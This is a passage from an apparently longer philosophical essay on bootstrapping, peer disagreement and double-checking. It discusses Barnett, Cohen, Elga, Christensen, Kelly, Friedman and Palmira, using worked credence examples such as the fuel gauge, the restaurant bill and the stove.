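Barnett sees nothing especially wrong with using a doubtful source to evaluate itself. Roxanne's mistake comes earlier, when she believes the tank is full because a gauge of unknown quality reads "full". She would be making the same mistake if she never considered the gauge's reliability and simply relied on its reading to drive across a desert.

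Barnett supports this by showing how hard it is to block her reasoning at a later step. If she is justified in believing that the gauge was right on each of ten days, it is hard to deny that she is justified in believing it made no errors. A reader may believe each sentence in a book and still expect a mistake somewhere, because the small risks add up over a long list of beliefs, but ten days is a short list. Once she believes that the gauge made no errors, she can hardly remain undecided about whether it is reliable. A gauge that picked one of five possible readings at random each day would be right ten days running only about once in ten million tries.

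According to Barnett, her credence in a reading on Day One should equal the source's *expected reliability*, which is the average of the reliabilities the source might have, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. This rule applies when she has no other reason to favour one answer over another. If she thinks a source of yes-or-no answers is equally likely to be always right or to be guessing, its expected reliability is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½, or ¾.

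Suppose Roxanne thinks the gauge is equally likely to be perfect or to pick one of five readings at random, and that the five fuel levels are equally likely. Its expected reliability is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅕, or 0.6. When she sees "full", her credence that the tank is full should rise from 0.2 to 0.6, but her credence that the reading is correct should stay at 0.6. Her credence that the gauge is perfect stays at 0.5, even after ten days of readings.

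Roxanne could instead check the tank with a dipstick that she knows is accurate. A perfect gauge would always match the dipstick, while a random one would have a one in five chance of matching. A single match therefore has a likelihood ratio of five and raises her credence that the gauge is perfect from 0.5 to about 0.83. Three matches raise it to over 0.99, and one mismatch shows that the gauge isn't perfect. When Roxanne bootstraps, she in effect treats ten unchecked readings as though a dipstick had confirmed each one.

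The same rule applies to milder cases. Barnett's Charles knows that his barometer is reliable, but not whether it is right 95 per cent of the time or always. If the two possibilities are equally likely, his credence in each reading should be 0.975, which is probably high enough to count as belief. Instead, he becomes certain of every reading for a hundred days and concludes that the barometer never errs. He is entitled to trust it, but his certainty rules out the roughly five mistakes that a 95 per cent barometer would be expected to make.

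This diagnosis is the most useful one for somebody with an actual gauge, because it specifies how far to trust a reading and explains why bootstrapping adds nothing. Its weakness is that it seems to require prior reason to trust everything, including eyesight, memory and reasoning, which nobody can check without using them. Barnett favours applying this requirement to outside sources, such as gauges and other people, but not to a person's own faculties. However, a person can also treat her own reasoning as something with a track record, as Hume's mathematician did, and then it looks much like an outside source.

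### Cohen's attempt to establish reliability without looking

Cohen agreed that people need some justification for trusting their eyes before they can learn anything by looking. In 2010 he proposed that they can get it without looking, by reasoning from a supposition, as logicians routinely do. For example, suppose there are 367 people in a hall. Then at least two of them share a birthday. We can conclude, without counting anyone, that *if* there are 367 people in the hall, at least two of them share a birthday.

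Cohen extended the method to rules that usually hold but can fail, such as the rule that a thing which looks red is red. A person with his eyes closed supposes that a certain card looks red and infers, by the rule, that it is red. He then drops the supposition and concludes that if the card looks red, it is red. He can do this for every card and every colour, and so gain some justification for trusting his colour vision. On this account, a person who later opens his eyes and goes through a stack of cards makes no mistake in his reasoning, but he gains no further reason to trust his eyes.

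Van Cleve (2015), in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, objects that it is the experience of a card looking red that justifies someone in believing it is red. Someone who only supposes that the card looks red isn't having that experience, so nothing yet justifies him in concluding, within the supposition, that it is red. He could draw that conclusion if he already knew that things that look red are usually red, but that is what he is trying to establish.

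Van Cleve supports the objection with an example from Descartes, who thought that an atheist could be certain of a geometrical theorem while perceiving its truth clearly and distinctly, but not the next day, when he only remembered having perceived it. Descartes claimed to avoid this problem because he believed he had proved, by way of God's existence, that whatever he perceives clearly and distinctly is true. But if Cohen's method worked, the atheist could easily establish the same principle. He would suppose that he clearly and distinctly perceived some claim, infer that the claim was true, and conclude that all such perceptions are true. Van Cleve thinks Descartes would rightly have objected to this.

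Van Cleve also finds a tension in Cohen's position. If an object's looking red is enough to justify believing that it is red, barring special reasons for doubt, then no prior justification for trusting one's eyes should be necessary. If prior justification is necessary, the rule Cohen uses in his supposition is incomplete. Cohen answered in correspondence that looking red is enough, but that the justification for trusting one's eyes is always available as well. He can hold both claims only if the eyes-closed argument works, and Van Cleve's first objection is a good reason to doubt that it does, since a person who only imagines a red card has no evidence yet about how his eyes respond to real ones.

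### Elga's horse races

Bootstrapping can also make a person look like a better judge than someone else. In an example from Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), you and a friend watch a race between two horses, and you consider her exactly as good as you at judging such races. You become confident that Horse A won, while she becomes equally confident that Horse B won. Elga asks whether you could reasonably be, say, 70 per cent confident that you are right.

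If you could, the disagreement would give you some evidence that you are the better judge, since you would think it likely that you got this race right and she got it wrong. Elga finds that absurd, and the absurdity is more obvious over a long series of races. Suppose neither of you is told who won. You only compare your judgments, and each time you disagree you give yourself a 70 per cent chance of being right. If you treat the races as independent, then after 20 disagreements you should be about 95 per cent confident that you were right in more than half of them. After 100, you should be over 99.99 per cent confident, though your only evidence of being the better judge would be your own opinion of each race.

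You would still be rating yourself above the other person without justification if the races weren't separate questions, and whatever made you right about one probably made you right about the others. In the extreme case, you would be 70 per cent confident that you were right every time, even though you began by thinking the two of you equally good.

Elga concludes that you should give your friend's verdict the same weight as your own. He says this holds even if you judged most of the races correctly, because comparing your verdicts with hers gives you no evidence that you did. He notes that the argument has the same form as the objection to reliabilism. Titelbaum's diagnosis also fits this case, because you could know before the first race that every disagreement would count in your favour. Your friend could use the same list of disagreements to argue that she is the better judge.

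You may still favour your own view if you have a reason that doesn't come from the disputed judgement. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and the day is hot, you might reasonably be 80 per cent confident that she is the one who is mistaken. The weather gives you an independent check, as the dipstick does for Roxanne. David Christensen's Independence principle likewise requires people to assess a disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute.

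The argument also applies to one person checking her own work. If she adds a column of numbers twice and always trusts the second total when the two differ, she will record every disagreement as the second attempt correcting the first, even if her second attempts are less accurate. The same is true of a language model that favors its own later answer.

### Adding the column again

When the treasurer of a small theatre adds up a month's ticket sales, gets $4,310, and adds them up again, she is using her own arithmetic to check itself, much as Roxanne uses her fuel gauge's readings to check the gauge. But the treasurer calculates the same total twice, so her results could differ. Roxanne compares each reading with a belief she has just copied from it, rather than with a second reading of the same fuel level, so a mismatch is impossible.

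For a check closer to re-adding, Roxanne could park, read the gauge, wait a minute and read it again. If the gauge shows one of five readings at random each time, the second will match the first only one time in five, so a match would be evidence against that fault. It wouldn't be evidence against a needle stuck at "full" or a gauge that reads a quarter of a tank too high, because either would give the same reading twice.

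The same limit applies to the reasoner in Case B of the first section. Her two matching runs nearly rule out a slip, but they were as likely to match with a faulty method as with a sound one. Her credence that the method is sound therefore stays at 0.94.

Suppose the treasurer calculates every month's total twice for two years, and the two totals match in 22 of the 24 months. The two mismatches suggest that she slips on roughly one run in 25, whereas Roxanne's ten matches didn't measure anything. But if the treasurer concludes from her 22 matches that her way of calculating the theatre's income is correct, she is bootstrapping too. She may have been adding refunds instead of subtracting them, in which case all of her matching totals could be wrong.

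To test the method, she needs a figure that would probably disagree with her total if the method were wrong, such as the amount that reached the theatre's bank account. A second source can be a separate object and still repeat the first one's error. If Roxanne had bought a blank dipstick and marked it by reading the gauge, its agreement with the gauge would not be evidence that the gauge was accurate.

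Melchior raises a more general worry about second sources. Someone who tests one thermometer with another may wonder whether both are inaccurate, and neither thermometer can settle that by itself. He argues that if the two could establish each other's reliability, Roxanne could do the same with her gauge on Monday and her gauge on Tuesday by treating them as two sources. This is a good reason to deny that agreement between two instruments *proves* both of them accurate, but some pairs are still better evidence than others. Two thermometers from different makers will seldom be wrong by the same amount, whereas a gauge that reads too high on Monday will probably read too high on Tuesday.

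## Two friends splitting a restaurant bill

Roxanne knew that her dipstick was accurate, but people more often check their answers against somebody no more reliable than they are, such as a friend doing the same sum. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) gives the standard example. Five people have finished dinner and agreed to add a 20 per cent tip and split the cost evenly. Everyone can see the total. You and your friend each work out the shares in your head. You become highly confident that each person owes $43, and your friend becomes highly confident that each owes $45.

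You and your friend are epistemic peers. You have both divided bills in your heads for years and nearly always agreed, and when you disagreed she was right as often as you were. Neither of you is unusually tired tonight or has had more wine than the other, and neither felt more or less sure of the sum than usual. Christensen thinks you should be much less confident of $43 and consider the two figures about equally likely to be right. Most philosophers who generally favour sticking to one's opinion agree with him about this case.

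He argues for it by asking what you should have thought before the bill came. If somebody had asked you then which of you would be more likely to be wrong if you disagreed, you should have said that the chances were even, given your records. You also knew that if you did disagree, you would have a calculation that seemed right to you. Now you have one, and so does she, but you expected this, so it can't be a reason to change your estimate.

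Christensen compares the two of you to people whose watches are the same make, a year old, and have both kept good time. If your watch reads 4:10 and your friend's reads 4:20, it would be silly to trust yours more because it is on your wrist.

Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011) calls the case Mental Math and reduces the party to two. Suppose the bill is $71.20, a figure the paper uses. Half is $35.60, and adding a 20% tip of $7.12 gives $42.72, which rounds up to $43, so you are right. Your friend would get $45 if she misremembered $35.60 as $37.60 when adding the tip. But you could have made a similar slip without noticing.

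### The Independence principle

Under Christensen's *Independence* principle, when another person's opinion conflicts with yours, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion to decide how much weight hers deserves. This rules out arguing that the share is $43, that your friend said $45, and that she must therefore have made the mistake. The principle also has to cover the intermediate steps in your reasoning. Otherwise you could dismiss her answer without mentioning $43, by pointing out that the share before rounding is $42.72, which makes $45 impossible.

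Without a rule like this, you could dismiss anyone who disagreed with you. Christensen imagines 17 fellow diners, all brilliant at mental arithmetic, who agree on $45. He thinks a person of ordinary ability who stayed just as confident of $43 would be grossly irrational, even if $43 were correct.

You may still use other things you know about the person. If a mother is sure her son is the best violinist in his school, you can discount her opinion because parents tend to overrate their children. That reason doesn't depend on what you thought of his playing.

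Independence covers only how to assess the other person, so you need a further principle for how far to change your mind. Christensen makes the pressure to revise depend on how strong your undisputed grounds are for thinking the other person *equally* reliable. You have years of such evidence about your friend, but hardly any about Christensen's example of a man in a foil hat, who believes that nearly everyone is deluded, on the authority of Elvis, whose image appeared in his waffle. If you instead had to revise your opinion whenever you lacked undisputed grounds for thinking yourself more reliable, you would have to give way to this man, because he disputes almost everything you believe.

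### When both friends have checked carefully

In a second case, which Christensen calls Careful Checking, you do the sum with pencil and paper and check it. You then redo it on a calculator you know works, and check the result in several other ways. You feel alert throughout and get $43 every time. Then your friend says she got $45. You saw her writing figures and pressing buttons, and she assures you that she worked slowly, felt clear-headed and got the same answer repeatedly.

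Many people feel that you should barely lower your confidence, and that something odd must have happened to your friend. Christensen largely shares this intuition, but it seems to conflict with Independence. You suspect her only because she said $45, which seems suspicious only because your own calculations gave $43. Ernest Sosa and Jennifer Lackey treated cases like this as counterexamples to the principle. Sosa writes, "Only based on our disagreement can I now demote him."

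Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, holds that how much a disagreement matters depends on how confident you were justified in being, together with what you know about your own situation.

High confidence alone doesn't justify keeping your answer when a friend disagrees, as an example in Christensen's first paper shows. A lottery has a million tickets, each printed with three six-digit numbers, and the holder adds them up and compares the total with the winning number in the newspaper. You add the numbers on your friend's ticket in your head, find no match, and are at least 99.9999 per cent sure that it lost. She adds them in her head and announces that she has won. Unless she is joking, your confidence should fall a long way.

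Some rough figures show how far. Suppose each of you gets such sums wrong one time in ten, and that a wrong total would equal the winning number one time in a million. There are two main possibilities:

- She won, you slipped and she added correctly: 0.000001 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 in 100 million.
- She lost, and her mistaken total happened to match: 0.1 × 0.000001, or 10 in 100 million.

The chance that the ticket lost is now only about 0.53. Your confidence was well justified, but it came mostly from the size of the lottery, which made a false announcement of a win nearly as unlikely as a real one.

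### Personal information

In replying to the critics, Christensen first points out that careful checking changes which explanations of a disagreement are likely. In Mental Math, the obvious explanation is that one of you made an ordinary slip. In Careful Checking this is very improbable, because the slip would have had to survive the paper, the calculator and all the other checks. If you still announce different answers, an odder explanation becomes likely. Perhaps one of you is drunk and not really checking, or has a strange mental disorder, or is joking, or is lying as part of a psychology experiment.

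You can rule out more of these for yourself than for your friend. You know that you aren't joking, and you can be fairly sure that you were paying attention and haven't taken any drugs. Lackey calls this *personal information*, and Christensen extends her term to include knowing that your own announcement was sincere.

A calculation with invented figures shows how the reply works:

| Chance of a wrong announcement | You | Your friend |
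|---|---|---|
| Everyday error | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Odd cause | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total, per million | 11 | 101 |

At least one of you gave a wrong answer, and the chance that you both did is small enough to ignore. The probability that your friend gave the wrong answer is therefore 101 ÷ (101 + 11), or about 0.90.

In Mental Math you have the same personal information, but it makes almost no difference. If each of you makes an everyday error one time in ten, and the odd causes are as rare as before, the probability that you are right is 0.500 to three decimal places. Your personal information matters more after careful checking, because checking removes the common errors and leaves the rare ones, which are the only ones you know more about in your own case than in your friend's. The checking itself gives you no advantage over a friend who has checked just as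 carefully.

Christensen argues that this reasoning respects Independence because it doesn't use the $43 figure. Before seeing the bill, you could have reasoned that if you and your friend both check your answers this carefully and still disagree, the problem is more likely to be with her, because you can be sure of more about yourself than about her.

The reply explains why you may favour your own figure, but with these numbers it doesn't fully justify the intuition that you should barely change your mind. Your friend's answer raises your chance of being wrong from about one in 91,000 to about one in ten. To be 99.9 per cent sure of $43, you would have to think she gives false totals for odd reasons about one time in a hundred. That is plausible if she likes practical jokes, but much less so if she is a serious accountant.

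Your friend can use the same argument. She knows that *she* isn't joking, so she may reasonably be 90 per cent confident of $45 while you are 90 per cent confident of $43. You can both be reasonable because each of you has information the other lacks. But the difference should shrink as you convince each other that you are sober and serious. Her assurances are some evidence of that, although someone determined to joke would give them too.

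The same kind of advantage can grow over a series of disagreements. Elga's horse races showed that a list of disagreements cannot by itself show that you are the better judge, but in Christensen's example you start out knowing more about your own source. Ninety-nine per cent of almanacs are right about 98 per cent of facts, and the other 1 per cent, published by the careless Acme, are right about only 1 per cent. You know that yours is a good one, but you don't know which kind a stranger has. If the two disagree about a single true-or-false claim, the probability that yours is right falls from 0.98 to about 0.60. If they disagree about 17 unrelated claims in a row, the stranger almost certainly has an Acme, and you can trust yours again on all of them.

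### A share larger than the bill

Christensen used an earlier version of this defence for a more extreme case, in which your friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. He thinks you may more or less ignore her, because you have checked your answer against common sense and she probably hasn't.

Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, makes two objections. One is that you know you did the common-sense check only by remembering your reasoning, so you haven't set that reasoning aside. This has some force for the $450 share, where the check is noticing that $450 is more than the bill. It has less force for Careful Checking, because a waiter who watched you could report, without knowing your answer, that you did the sum four times and used a calculator.

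Bogardus also objects that you should still dismiss an answer of $450 if you learned that your friend had used exactly your methods, including the common-sense check. On his account, you *just see* that a share can't exceed the bill, as you just see that two and two make four. But you rely on memory and calculation to conclude that the share is $43, and your friend, relying on theirs, has reached a different answer.

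This fits ordinary cases well, but it requires some way to tell seeing the truth from seeming to see it. Christensen describes two people with savant abilities who can look at an eight-digit number and "see" whether it is prime. Both are extremely accurate, though not perfect. If they disagree about a number, each should become less confident, even though each still seems to see the answer. A better reason to dismiss the $450 may be the one Christensen gives in his later paper for dismissing a friend's claim that 2 + 2 = 5. She is far more likely to be teasing you than to sincerely believe it after checking.

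### Kelly's objection that the original evidence still counts

Kelly has a simpler explanation of the $450 case. The total on the bill is also evidence, and it far outweighs your friend's opinion. He thinks views like Christensen's mistakenly let people's opinions replace the evidence those opinions are based on.

In his main example, two peers study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. One, whom Christensen calls Right, arrives at 0.2, and the other, Wrong, arrives at 0.8. If they give their opinions equal weight and split the difference, both end up at 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that they should have to move equally far when only one of them had judged the evidence correctly.

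In another of Kelly's cases, both peers misjudge the evidence. It supports a credence of 0.3 in a claim, but one peer's credence is 0.7 and the other's is 0.9, and they settle on 0.8 after comparing them. Neither was entitled to so high a credence before they met. Kelly objects that two people shouldn't be able to make a baseless opinion reasonable just by discovering that they share it.

He then applies the argument to a single person. If two peers' opinions replace the original evidence, it is hard to see why one person's opinion wouldn't do the same. If a woman studies the evidence and comes to believe the claim to degree 0.7, that belief would then be reasonable simply because she holds it.

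Kelly does give some weight to peers' opinions. A mathematician with a correct proof should still become less confident if a respected colleague examines it and declares it unsound. On Kelly's Total Evidence View, what it is reasonable to believe depends on both the original evidence and the peers' opinions, and which matters more varies by case.

Christensen agrees that Wrong's final credence isn't reasonable, but denies that his own view implies it is. Splitting the difference is the correct response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement. It doesn't repair earlier mistakes, which would be a lot to expect of a rule about disagreement. Right's 0.5 is reasonable because she handled both the original evidence and the disagreement correctly, whereas Wrong handled only the disagreement correctly.

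Kelly replied to this too, arguing that after Right and Wrong compare notes, they have the same evidence and the same credence, so it seems that either both are reasonable or neither is. Christensen answers that a fact about how somebody reasoned can matter differently to different people. If there is a 50 per cent chance that Christensen has taken a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing, he should be much less confident of his solution to an algebra problem. Another person solving the same problem can ignore the drug, because it affects only Christensen.

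Suppose you do a calculation in your head, get 43, and then reflect on the fact that you got 43. Christensen thinks this reflection shouldn't change your confidence at all. But if you learn that a reliable friend also got 43, you should become more confident, because her answer, unlike your own, is a check on your reasoning.

That is why Right and an outsider should have different credences. An outsider who has seen the evidence and learned both opinions can treat Right's opinion as support for 0.2 and Wrong's as support for 0.8, so her credence should be somewhere below 0.5. Right can't count her own opinion as a further reason to hold it. This also answers the argument about the single person, because her own credence of 0.7 is not extra evidence for her.

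Not everyone accepts that people should treat their own opinions so differently from other people's. White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether you should instead view your conclusions and a friend's as an outsider would, like the readings of two thermometers. The paper explores the difficulties with either answer.

Christensen's most persuasive argument for setting the original reasoning aside uses the restaurant bill. Given a total of $71.20 and a 20 per cent tip, it is mathematically certain that each share is $43, so there is no chance that it is $45. If you gave the mathematical reasons their full strength and then added your friend's opinion, her opinion could never make any difference. Nor could the opinions of 17 experts, or the knowledge that you often make mistakes. Anyone who thinks these things should lower your confidence, as Kelly does, must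 therefore let you discount the calculation to some extent. Christensen admits that he has no general rule for how much to discount it.

Kelly is surely right that the bill remains relevant. But Right and Wrong each think they have judged the evidence correctly, so telling them to follow the evidence won't help them find out who has. In the restaurant, redoing the sum is an obvious way to consult the evidence again.

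### Redoing the sum after a disagreement

Elga counts our own past and future selves among the advisors whose opinions we have to weigh. On this view, when you add up the bill again, you are consulting yourself as a second advisor. The new answer can be as good evidence as a friend's, or no better than remembering that you got $43 the first time.

Reflecting on your answer has a likelihood ratio of one, because you would remember getting $43 whether or not it was right. In Case A of the first section's model, where all errors are slips, a matching second run had a ratio of 90, which is as strong as an independent friend's agreement. In Case B, where most errors come from a faulty method, the ratio was only about 1.7.

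Now suppose that you have got $43 and your friend $45, so that your credence in $43 is 0.50. (This ignores the small chance that both of you are wrong.) Either of you may then redo the sum in your head:

| What happens next | Credence in $43, Case A | Credence in $43, Case B |
|---|---|---|
| You get $43 again | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| You get $45 this time | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| You get $43 again and she gets $45 again | 0.50 | 0.50 |

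Getting $43 again multiplies your even odds by 90 in Case A, but only by about 1.7 in Case B.

Getting $45 on the second run is strong evidence that your friend is right in both cases. In Case B, the probability of getting $45 is about 0.38 if she is right and 0.004 if you are, which again gives a ratio of 90. A faulty method makes a second run less likely to reveal your mistake, but no more likely to produce your friend's figure by accident. So if you get $45, you can be about equally confident that she was right whether or not you trust your method.

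This assumes that you redo the sum honestly. You now know both figures, and you may want to win the argument. Suppose this bias means you would get $43 again three times in ten when it is wrong, and still nine times in ten when it is right. Then the likelihood ratio in Case A falls from 90 to 3, and your credence rises only to 0.75. Or you may trust your friend and unconsciously steer towards $45, and then changing your answer is weaker evidence than the table suggests. It would be better to redo the sum before she tells you her figure, or to ask someone who hasn't heard either figure.

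If your friend also redoes the sum and gets $45 again, her second run cancels yours, and the probability that you are right returns to 0.50. But in Case A, one of you would have had to make the same slip twice, and the probability that you would both repeat your answers is only 0.009. In Case B it is about 0.53, nearly 60 times as high. If you first thought the two cases equally likely, you should now strongly suspect that one of you is using a faulty method. Redoing the sum in your heads the same way is unlikely to show which of you it is.

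For example, your friend may think that adding 20 per cent to a price means dividing it by 0.8, because taking 20 per cent off means multiplying by 0.8. She divides $71.20 by 0.8 to get $89, halves that to get $44.50, and rounds up to $45. Her arithmetic is correct, so she will get $45 every time, on paper or on a calculator.

The 0.63 for Case B also depends on your methods going wrong independently. If you both use the same method, with the same faults, a disagreement means at least one of you has slipped in applying it. Redoing the sum is then much more useful. If you get $43 again, your credence should rise to about 0.94, the same ceiling as in the first section.

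If you have both repeated your answers, you could work backwards from them instead. Two shares of $45 come to $90, which is $18.80 more than the bill. Rounding up can account for less than $2 of that, which leaves more than $16.80, well over 20 per cent of $71.20. Two shares of $43 come to $86, which is $14.80 more than the bill. A 20 per cent tip is $14.24, and the other 56 cents come from rounding.

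## Going back to check the stove

The friends in the restaurant redid their sum because they disagreed, but people also check things when nobody has disagreed and they have no particular reason to suspect a mistake. *Checking Again* (Friedman, 2019) describes someone who cooks breakfast, turns off the stove and gets ready for work. He is fairly sure that the stove is off, but he glances at the dial before leaving, to be safe, and sees that it is in the off position. Outside, he wonders whether he read it correctly and goes back to look again. Then he wonders whether the dial is broken, so he feels the burner, which is cold. Then he wonders whether his hand was close enough, so he phones a neighbour, and then a friend in case the neighbour is unreliable.

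The first glance seems sensible, and by the time he is making phone calls something has gone wrong. But if he knew all along that the stove was off, even the first glance is hard to explain, because on a common view people inquire in order to know. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus used this point against philosophers who claimed accurate knowledge of nature, arguing that by their own account they had nothing left to investigate. *Checking and the Argument from Inquiry*, which discusses Sextus, gives an example of how odd it can sound to claim to know something and still ask about it: "I know that the stove is off, but I'm curious: Is the stove off?"

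But some people clearly should check what they already know. In an example from the philosopher Jessica Brown, a surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient on the operating table, she stops to read the notes. A puzzled student asks whether she knows which kidney it is. A nurse answers that of course she does, but she shouldn't operate before checking.

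### What the checker is after

Friedman thinks inquiring into a question means suspending judgement about it. The man at the door believes the stove is off, then suspends judgement, looks, and believes it again. She thinks he can do this once without fault, because the same evidence can make it reasonable either to believe something or to suspend judgement about it, but not both at once.

Woodard, in *Why Double-Check?*, objects that this makes careful people worse off than careless ones. Alysha has studied hard for a maths exam and finishes early enough to check her answers. Brad has no time to check his. If Alysha had to give up her knowledge while checking, Brad would know answers during those last minutes that she didn't, simply because he had prepared less. Woodard argues that a person can know something and reasonably double-check it at the same time, since she can still improve on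 knowledge in several ways:

- Deming knows that she locked her door, but goes back and tries to open it so that she can be *certain*.
- Sam remembers packing a small bottle of hot sauce on Monday for a trip on Saturday. He looks in his bag on Thursday, which makes his belief more *resilient*, meaning that later evidence is less likely to make him abandon it.
- Carla's team knows from light microscopy that blood platelets contain structures called dense bodies. The team looks for them again with an electron microscope, which works by different physical processes. This makes the researchers' belief more *sensitive to error*, because the second microscope could expose mistakes that the first would miss.

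"I know that I bought the tickets, but I'm double-checking" sounds odd by itself, but normal once the speaker adds a purpose, such as "just to be sure." Woodard does not count it as double-checking when someone only goes through the motions, such as a woman who is certain she bought cinema tickets and looks up the confirmation only to reassure an anxious friend.

Haziza, in *Inquiring and Making Sure*, accepts such cases but still holds that inquiry aims at knowledge. People often reasonably pursue an aim they have already achieved, because they can't tell that they have achieved it. Beth reasonably knocks on Ann's door at seven, as Ann asked her to, even if Ann woke up two minutes earlier. In the same way, the surgeon makes sure that she knows which kidney to remove. Deming is also making sure that the door is locked. If she finds it open, she locks it, whereas the surgeon corrects her belief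 if she finds that she had the wrong kidney in mind. The man with the stove is like Deming, since he wants the stove to be off as well as to know that it is.

Woodard and Haziza agree that the checker may check, and disagree mostly about how to describe her aim. But making sure does not always involve finding anything out. In one of Haziza's examples, a driver who can't remember locking the car presses the lock button on the key. This makes it more likely that the car is locked, but doesn't tell the driver whether it was locked before.

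### Looking at the dial and replaying the memory

A check has to be able to reveal a mistake. In *Knowing and Checking* (2019), Melchior argues that checking requires a *sensitive* method, one that would not have indicated that a claim was true if it had been false. On his definition, someone has checked that a claim is true if she deliberately used a suitable method to find out, and the method correctly indicated that the claim was true. For a method to be suitable, it mainly has to be sensitive.

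Knowing something seems to require less than checking it. In an example from Ernest Sosa, a man drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his apartment building and knows that it will soon be in the basement. He would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged on the way down, which almost never happens. So he knows where the bag will be, but he hasn't checked, because to do that he would have to go down and look.

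Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, uses this idea to explain a kitchen version of Roxanne's fuel gauge. Florian weighs his coffee on his best scales, then wonders whether they still work. He can't find out from their own reading, but he can check them against his backup scales, even if he thinks those are slightly less accurate, because they might show a different weight.

Glancing at the stove passes the same test. If the man had left it on, the dial would almost certainly be in another position, and he would see that. The glance gives him information he didn't have at the front door. Replaying his memory of turning the knob usually gives him none. If he forgot this morning, he may be remembering turning the same knob yesterday, and that memory will seem just as convincing the next time he recalls it. He is like Wittgenstein's traveller picturing the timetable. The first careful replay might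 still help, because he might realise that the phone rang just as he was reaching for the knob. Later replays add practically nothing.

Melchior's sensitivity differs a little from the likelihood ratio because it depends only on what would happen in the most similar situation in which the claim is false. For the stove, that is probably one in which the man forgot to turn the knob and the dial works normally, so a glance counts as sensitive even though it would miss a broken dial. The likelihood ratio counts broken dials in proportion to how common they are, which makes it more useful for deciding whether to check again. Sensitivity also needs some adjustment for arithmetic because a correct sum could not have been false, so it is better to ask whether the check would have given a different result if the reasoner's *answer* had been wrong.

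Weatherson also needs the idea to defend his own theory of knowledge. He holds that whether someone knows something depends partly on her practical interests, and that she can reason from what she knows without epistemic risk. Brown's surgeon looks like a counterexample. If she knows it is the left kidney, she could reason "it is the left kidney, therefore it is the left kidney" and pick up the scalpel.

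He replies that this reasoning is valid and starts from something she knows, but doesn't give her what she wants, which is a belief she would have corrected if she had misremembered the morning's examination. To get that, she has to set her memory aside and rely on the notes. Hospitals have good reason to make every surgeon do this, since a simple rule of always checking probably works best on average, even if it makes no difference to this patient.

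Weatherson treats disagreement in the same way. Repeating the original inquiry can reveal what he calls performance errors (roughly, slips) but not competence errors (roughly, systematic errors). A peer's disagreement is therefore a reason to try a different approach to the question. In his example, Efrosyni has already done a calculation by two techniques when she hears that a peer disagrees, and he thinks she typically needs to do nothing more. That seems right if the peer did the sum once in his head, but too lenient if the peer has checked as thoroughly as she has, as in Christensen's Careful Checking case.

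### Palmira's duty to double-check

*Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, by Palmira, describes someone who, unlike the man with the stove, has evidence that something is wrong. Andrea remembers the prices of the courses she had at dinner, adds them in her head and correctly concludes that she owes $45. A trustworthy person then tells her that she has taken a pill that very probably makes her mental arithmetic unreliable without her noticing. The pill has had no effect, but Palmira argues that Andrea still has a duty to double-check the bill, as does anyone who gets strong enough higher-order evidence that they have reasoned badly.

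He defends the duty by considering what normally happens after such a warning. When a trustworthy person says that you have taken a pill like this, the pill has usually worked. Andrea's $45 would then be wrong, and by checking she would learn the real cost, say $43. Checking in response to such warnings is therefore a reliable way to reach knowledge. He also points out that a friend could fairly criticise Andrea for not checking when she had a phone in her hand and the waiter was on his way over. The friend would be right to trust her arithmetic less in future, even though $45 was correct. (If she were late to meet someone at the airport, she should leave at once, but Palmira thinks that in this case a practical reason outweighs the duty without cancelling it.)

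Andrea can check directly, by using a calculator or asking the manager. She can also check indirectly, by taking a test for the pill's effects or finding out whether her informant knows anything about pills. She learns nothing new about the bill from the indirect checks, only whether to take the warning seriously.

None of these methods is just a re-run, and Palmira's defence of the duty implies that a re-run would not be enough. The defence depends on what a check would reveal if the pill had worked, but in that case Andrea would redo the sum with the same impaired arithmetic. As with Aisha's hypoxia, a matching total would reassure Andrea only if the errors were random, and she doesn't know whether they would be. The calculator is a good check because the pill affects only mental arithmetic. If it affected her memory for prices, she would type the same wrong prices into the calculator and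 would need the menu instead.

Most philosophers who think Andrea shouldn't go on believing the $45 figure explain this by *defeat*: the warning takes away her justification for the belief. Palmira's account starts instead from the duty to check. If Andrea ought to double-check the bill, she isn't allowed to treat the question as settled. But if she were allowed to keep her belief, she would be allowed to treat the question as settled. So she isn't allowed to keep the belief.

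He has two main arguments for preferring this account:

- On one version of the defeat view, Andrea has to set her original reasoning aside, as Christensen's Independence principle requires. But philosophers disagree about this view too, so its supporters seem obliged to set aside their own reasons for holding it. Someone who defends the duty to double-check against a peer also has to stop treating it as settled, but she can go on using her arguments for it.
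- On another version, the warning makes it rational for Andrea to think that her belief is irrational, and this in turn makes the belief irrational. Palmira derives a contradiction from this. Andrea did the sum correctly, so her belief is rational. It follows that she can't rationally think it irrational, yet the warning is strong enough to make that rational.

The second argument is not convincing, because a supporter of the defeat view will say that Andrea's belief stopped being rational when she heard the warning. The duty to double-check also doesn't settle how confident she should be before she checks. Suppose she has no phone, can't find the manager, and has to put cash on the table now. Palmira says the duty still applies to her, because it is enough that people in general can double-check. That won't help her decide how much to leave, whereas a lower credence in $45 would. But he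 is right that the case for checking doesn't depend on defeat, since Deming had good reason to try her door even though nothing had cast doubt on her belief.

### When to stop

Friedman asks what is wrong with the man who keeps going back to the stove, apart from the time he wastes. His evidence does improve, because the dial, the burner and the neighbour are all different tests. But she argues that it eventually becomes too good for him to keep checking, because each check requires him to suspend judgement again, and at some point that is no longer reasonable. She compares him to a party guest who has been chatting with Joe on the sofa, leaves the room to get snacks, and says that she doesn't know whether Joe is at the party. Friedman gives no fixed number of checks, and thinks that the limit may depend on what is at stake. She doesn't object to his receiving more evidence, for example if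 the building's superintendent happens to phone and say that the stove is off.

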